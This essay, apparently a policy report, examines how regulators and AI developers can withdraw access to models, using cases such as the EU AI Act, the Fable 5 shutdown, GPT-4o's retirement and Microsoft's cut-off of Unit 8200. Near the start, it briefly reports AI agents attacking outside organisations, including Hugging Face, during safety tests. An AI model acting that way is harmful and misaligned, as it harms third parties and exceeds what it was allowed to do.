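The European Union already has a law of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

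The Commission would be unlikely to remove a model in an evening, because it normally gathers evidence first and can negotiate binding commitments before it demands anything. This process protects companies against a mistake like the one Anthropic alleges, but it could be too slow if a model really were already helping attackers.

A European restriction would also be easier to carry out selectively. It would apply to the EU market, so an operator could block connections from EU countries without checking users' nationality. Users in the United States would keep access. Some people in the EU would get around the block by disguising their location, as some do with OpenAI's block on China.

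The first test of these powers concerns the models that attacked outside organisations during safety tests in the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission's AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

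Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the law doesn't apply, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies win this argument, European regulators could restrict a finished product but would have little power over testing, the stage at which models broke into Hugging Face and other organisations. Withdrawing a public model would not have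 stopped those attacks, because the agents were running inside the developers' own tests.

### Do any of these rules reach open-weight models?

The June order ended everyone's access to two models but did not affect Kimi K2.7, which has open weights. The blogger adakonig writes in *The Wrong Lever* that "Open weights do not answer the phone." The Commerce Department could have written to Moonshot, the model's developer, but as a Chinese company Moonshot had little reason to obey, and it could not have switched off the copies that other people were running.

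American export rules also exempt published software. According to the Harvard essay, even Anthropic might be able to use this exemption for Fable, because so many people had access. The exemption fits open-weight models much better, since anyone can download and keep them. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open-weight models.

European law goes further, at least in principle. The AI Act spares developers of open-source models some paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The Commission could therefore tell a foreign developer to stop offering such an open-weight model in the EU. European cloud companies might also drop it to avoid trouble. But a criminal in the EU who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

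A government has its best chance of stopping an open-weight model before the developer publishes the weights. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. In November, a call from the White House might have persuaded Amazon to wait, and a formal order might have forced it to, though Amazon could have challenged the order in court. By 2 December, copies may already have been on computers all over the world.

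## Does widespread use make access harder to withdraw?

Once Amazon had published Ergo's weights, nobody could withdraw the model. An operator can switch off a hosted model, even one with hundreds of millions of users, but shutting down one that widely used also hurts many people who have done nothing wrong.

As use of a model grows and customers come to depend on it, they have more to lose from a cut-off, so the threat of one should influence them more. But carrying out the threat would also have worse consequences, which may make the operator hesitate, and customers who fear a cut-off may arrange alternatives.

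### When does the threat work?

Suppose a customer would gain $200,000 by breaking the operator's rules and lose $1 million if the operator cut it off. If it cares only about money, it will obey as long as it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20%. If it then builds more products on the model, so that losing access would cost $10 million, any chance above 2% is enough to deter it.

But a customer that pays the operator a large sum each year may decide that the real chance of losing access is only 1%, and break the rules anyway. It could also sign up with a second supplier. If that reduces its potential loss to $1 million, the operator again needs a 20% chance of withdrawal to deter it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that dependence strengthens a threat only if the customer believes the threat and has no good substitute.

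### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and analyse recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a Guardian report, says the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and was stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian revealed the project on 6 August 2025, and on 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

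Microsoft did not look at the recordings. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, told staff that Microsoft had respected its customer's privacy and examined only its own business records, such as accounts and emails. These records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. Microsoft could have cut the unit off at any time, but it acted only after journalists had investigated.

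The unit had seven weeks to prepare. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them in Amazon's cloud. A well-equipped customer can move even a huge archive to another supplier fairly quickly. At 100 gigabits a second, 8,000 terabytes would take about a week to transfer.

Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and lost no operational ability, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). They would probably not have admitted to serious damage, but analysts cited by Israel Hayom (2025) also thought the move was unlikely to paralyse the unit. The analysts said its analysis might become less efficient in the short term, because Azure had supplied processing and AI models as well as storage. The cut-off ended Microsoft's part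 in this surveillance, which probably continued after some disruption.

Microsoft also kept most of its business with the Israeli defence ministry. According to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, the ministry still buys its software, cloud services and AI services, including translation.

The ministry has since reduced its dependence on Microsoft. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, reports estimates that defence units have moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. That would leave Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. Israel had been encouraging public bodies to switch to those two companies since 2021, so the cut-off may only have sped up the move.

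Globes also reports that Amazon and Google are believed to have accepted contract terms that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. If so, Microsoft's decision helped push its customer towards suppliers that are less able to cut it off. Berger expects other security agencies to draw a similar lesson. He thinks they may avoid relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if companies cut off such customers more often.

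### Six weeks without Claude

Windsurf makes a programming tool that lets users choose between AI models from several companies. In early June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct access to the Claude 3 models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

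By July, Windsurf had more than 350 business customers and hundreds of thousands of daily users, according to *Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf* (Wu, 2025). Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before the acquisition, describes how the company coped. It bought Claude capacity from other providers, but they couldn't supply enough at short notice. It also stopped offering the models directly to free users and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf but not the people who used its product, who could still use Claude there with their own Anthropic API key.

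The OpenAI deal collapsed, Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf instead, and by 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude again. In TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), a Windsurf executive said that usage had not dropped significantly, though getting Claude back had been users' top request. He had reason to play down the damage and gave no numbers. But a tool that already offers several models is well placed to survive losing one for six weeks, as Windsurf did.

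Anthropic wasn't trying to make Windsurf follow a safety rule, so the case doesn't show whether threatening to withdraw access would have achieved that. But it gives customers a good reason to keep a second supplier, since the first may cut them off for purely commercial reasons.

### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, from the app the same day. ChatGPT automatically moved users' old conversations to the new model. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Many of them complained, and on 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users. He had done so by 12 August. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he called it a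 mistake to have suddenly removed models that people depended on in their work.

Some of the protesters had practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, describes users who had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building work processes around its answers. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, such as a sense of companionship. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study of 61,846 posts, concludes that a newer version doesn't necessarily replace an older one for its users. Both studies covered people campaigning to keep the model, so they explain why these people cared but not how many users agreed with them.

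If a product is risky partly because people become attached to it, stronger attachment increases both the risk and the resistance to withdrawing it. A few days before the launch, OpenAI had said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people who objected most to losing the model may have included some of those it was most likely to harm.

In September 2025, OpenAI adopted a compromise that let ChatGPT switch to another model when a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Users kept GPT-4o for most purposes but could lose it in the conversations that worried OpenAI most. Anthropic similarly passes Fable's riskier biology requests to a weaker model.

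On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". OpenAI (2026) explained that it had by then made its newer models warmer and more customisable in response to the complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This percentage understates the remaining demand, because only paying customers could choose the model. If OpenAI measured it against the 700 million weekly users of August 2025, 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

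Some ChatGPT users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI did not give in. It had spent six months moving people to other models and copying some of what they liked about GPT-4o. That is a sensible way to retire an ageing product, but an operator that discovers a dangerous ability in a model can't wait six months to withdraw it.

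### How customers reacted to the Fable shutdown

The US order of June 2026 left no time for a transition. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Some may have been badly disrupted, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few organisations can come to depend on a new model that quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could go back to what they had been using the week before.

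Some companies may have depended on Fable without choosing it, because certain products automatically switch to a supplier's newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and programming systems for anything that called either model, and to redirect those requests. The law firm also advised them to check whether any outside supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model on their behalf.

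Switching models can involve more than changing a setting. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might first have to check its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any requirements in its industry. A bank that has spent three months validating one model for loan applications can't safely replace it without validating the new one, even if the new model is better.

About 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the Fable 5 ban. They argued that it disarmed defenders while Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 filled the gap, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute in ability, because Anthropic still offered Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 hacked only about as well as older Claude models. But a defender whose requests Opus refused might still have preferred GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did a month later.

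Foreign governments worried more about future orders than about this one. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission was assessing the practical consequences, and that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. In France, the politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral, so that officials in Washington could not switch off essential services.

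None of these calls for action was an adopted plan, and using a European company would solve only part of the problem. A French hospital that used a model on Mistral's servers would be safer from an American order, but Mistral or the French government could still cut it off. To avoid that too, the hospital would need its own copy of the weights and the machines to run them.

### Are seven models better than one?

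Organisations already use an average of seven models, according to a survey by F5 reported in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). F5 sells networking and security products and may gain business from customers with complicated systems. The survey does not show that the June shutdown caused organisations to use several models. They also do so to save money or because different models suit different jobs.

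An organisation that uses seven models may not be able to replace one with another. In the same survey, 52% of organisations chained or coordinated several models. An insurer might use one model to read claims, a second to check them for fraud and a third to write the reply, and losing any of these could stop the whole process.

Adding models can make a customer much safer from a cut-off or much more exposed to one, depending on whether the models can replace each other or are all needed. Suppose that each of seven models has a 5% chance of being unavailable on a given day, and that these chances are independent. If any one of them can do the job, the chance that all seven are unavailable is 0.05⁷, or less than one in a billion. If the job needs all seven, the chance that at least one is unavailable is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

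The chances of losing access to different models also aren't independent when the models come from the same company, run in the same cloud or fall under the same government. A customer that uses Claude, GPT and Gemini can survive a dispute with Anthropic, but one American law could affect all three.

### Clouds and products in between

Resale makes it harder to decide who should lose access. For example, a nurse might type a question into a hospital's scheduling app, whose maker sends it to Claude on Amazon's Bedrock. Amazon knows the app's maker but probably not the nurse, and Anthropic may know neither. The hospital may not know that the app uses Claude.

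If someone at that hospital misuses the app, Amazon can suspend the maker's account, but that would also cut off every other hospital that uses the app. Otherwise, Amazon has to ask the maker to find and remove the person responsible. The maker can target the misuse much more precisely, but only if it keeps good records and is willing to upset its customer.

An excluded customer can also get access through resellers. Windsurf replaced some of its lost access with Claude from other providers. A developer can prevent this by making its cloud partners apply the same ban, as Anthropic does with Chinese-owned companies, but it then relies on each partner to recognise the customer.

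Even when a developer simply wants to retire a model, different customers lose it at different times. GPT-4o's final retirement will have taken 11 months:

| How customers reached GPT-4o | Last date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| API, as the continually updated version from ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 |
| Microsoft's cloud, standard service | 31 March 2026 |
| API, as fixed versions from 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

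The Microsoft date comes from a Microsoft Learn answer (2026) to a customer who feared that the February deadline would break a working product. According to the answer, Microsoft's cloud had its own timetable.

Business customers generally get more warning than people who use an app. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from the API, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster, but it announced GPT-4o's removal only three months ahead. Some developers may also be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its official shutdown. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets companies and universities keep certain older ChatGPT models for a limited time.

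These arrangements are reasonable for a model that is merely old, but the operator of a dangerous model would need to close every access route at once, as Anthropic did with Fable. A promise of six months' notice needn't prevent this if the contract makes an exception for safety and customers have planned for sudden withdrawal.

### Would there be room elsewhere?

A second supplier helps a customer only if it has spare computing power. Windsurf knew where else to buy Claude but couldn't get enough of it within a week. The problem would be far worse if a leading company closed its whole service and millions of customers looked for replacements on the same day.

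Spare capacity may also be getting scarcer. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world's computers can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold, according to Mantell and Stewart. Emberson and Sevilla consider the two hard to compare directly, so the estimate is rough.

Suppose one company handles 30% of all requests to AI models, and its rivals handle the other 70% using 90% of their capacity. If the first company shut down, its rivals could take on about another 8% of all requests, or roughly a quarter of its traffic, and they would probably raise their prices.

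Open-weight models give customers more companies to choose from, because any cloud with enough chips can run them. Hardly anyone can say exactly how much of the world's AI use runs on them. A cloud company can count the requests it handles, but a hospital that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines doesn't have to report its use to anyone. Knowing how far these models lag in capability doesn't help either, since a model that is four months behind might have a handful of users or millions.

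### One model, one customer or the whole service

How much damage a withdrawal does depends mainly on what the operator leaves running.

| What the operator withdraws | Example | Who loses access | What they can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of request | GPT-4o for sensitive conversations | People who raise that subject | Another of the operator's models, often automatically |
| One model | Fable 5 | Everyone who uses that model | The operator's other models |
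| One customer | Windsurf | The customer and possibly its own users | Another company's models |
| The whole service | Every Claude model at once (hypothetical) | All customers, including those who use it through other products | Other companies, if they have room |

Blocking one kind of request remains practical at almost any scale of use, because most users never notice. Withdrawing a whole model is also practical while customers have a good older one to return to. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. If testers had found a serious danger in GPT-5 the following week, OpenAI would have had to restore an older model before withdrawing it. An operator can withdraw a new model much more easily if it keeps the previous one running for a few months.

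An operator can cut off one customer just as easily when a model is widely used, but a large customer is likely to find another supplier. Withdrawing access works best against a customer who needs that particular model, and worst against a state agency with its own engineers and seven weeks' warning. If the customer resells the model, the operator also has to consider thousands of users it has never dealt with.

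Closing a whole service is technically no harder than closing two models, which Anthropic did in less than five hours. But closing a whole service would do enormous damage, so customers have good reason to doubt any threat to do it except in an emergency. Ordinary customers would have one evening to stop using Claude, while even the Trump administration allowed itself up to six months.
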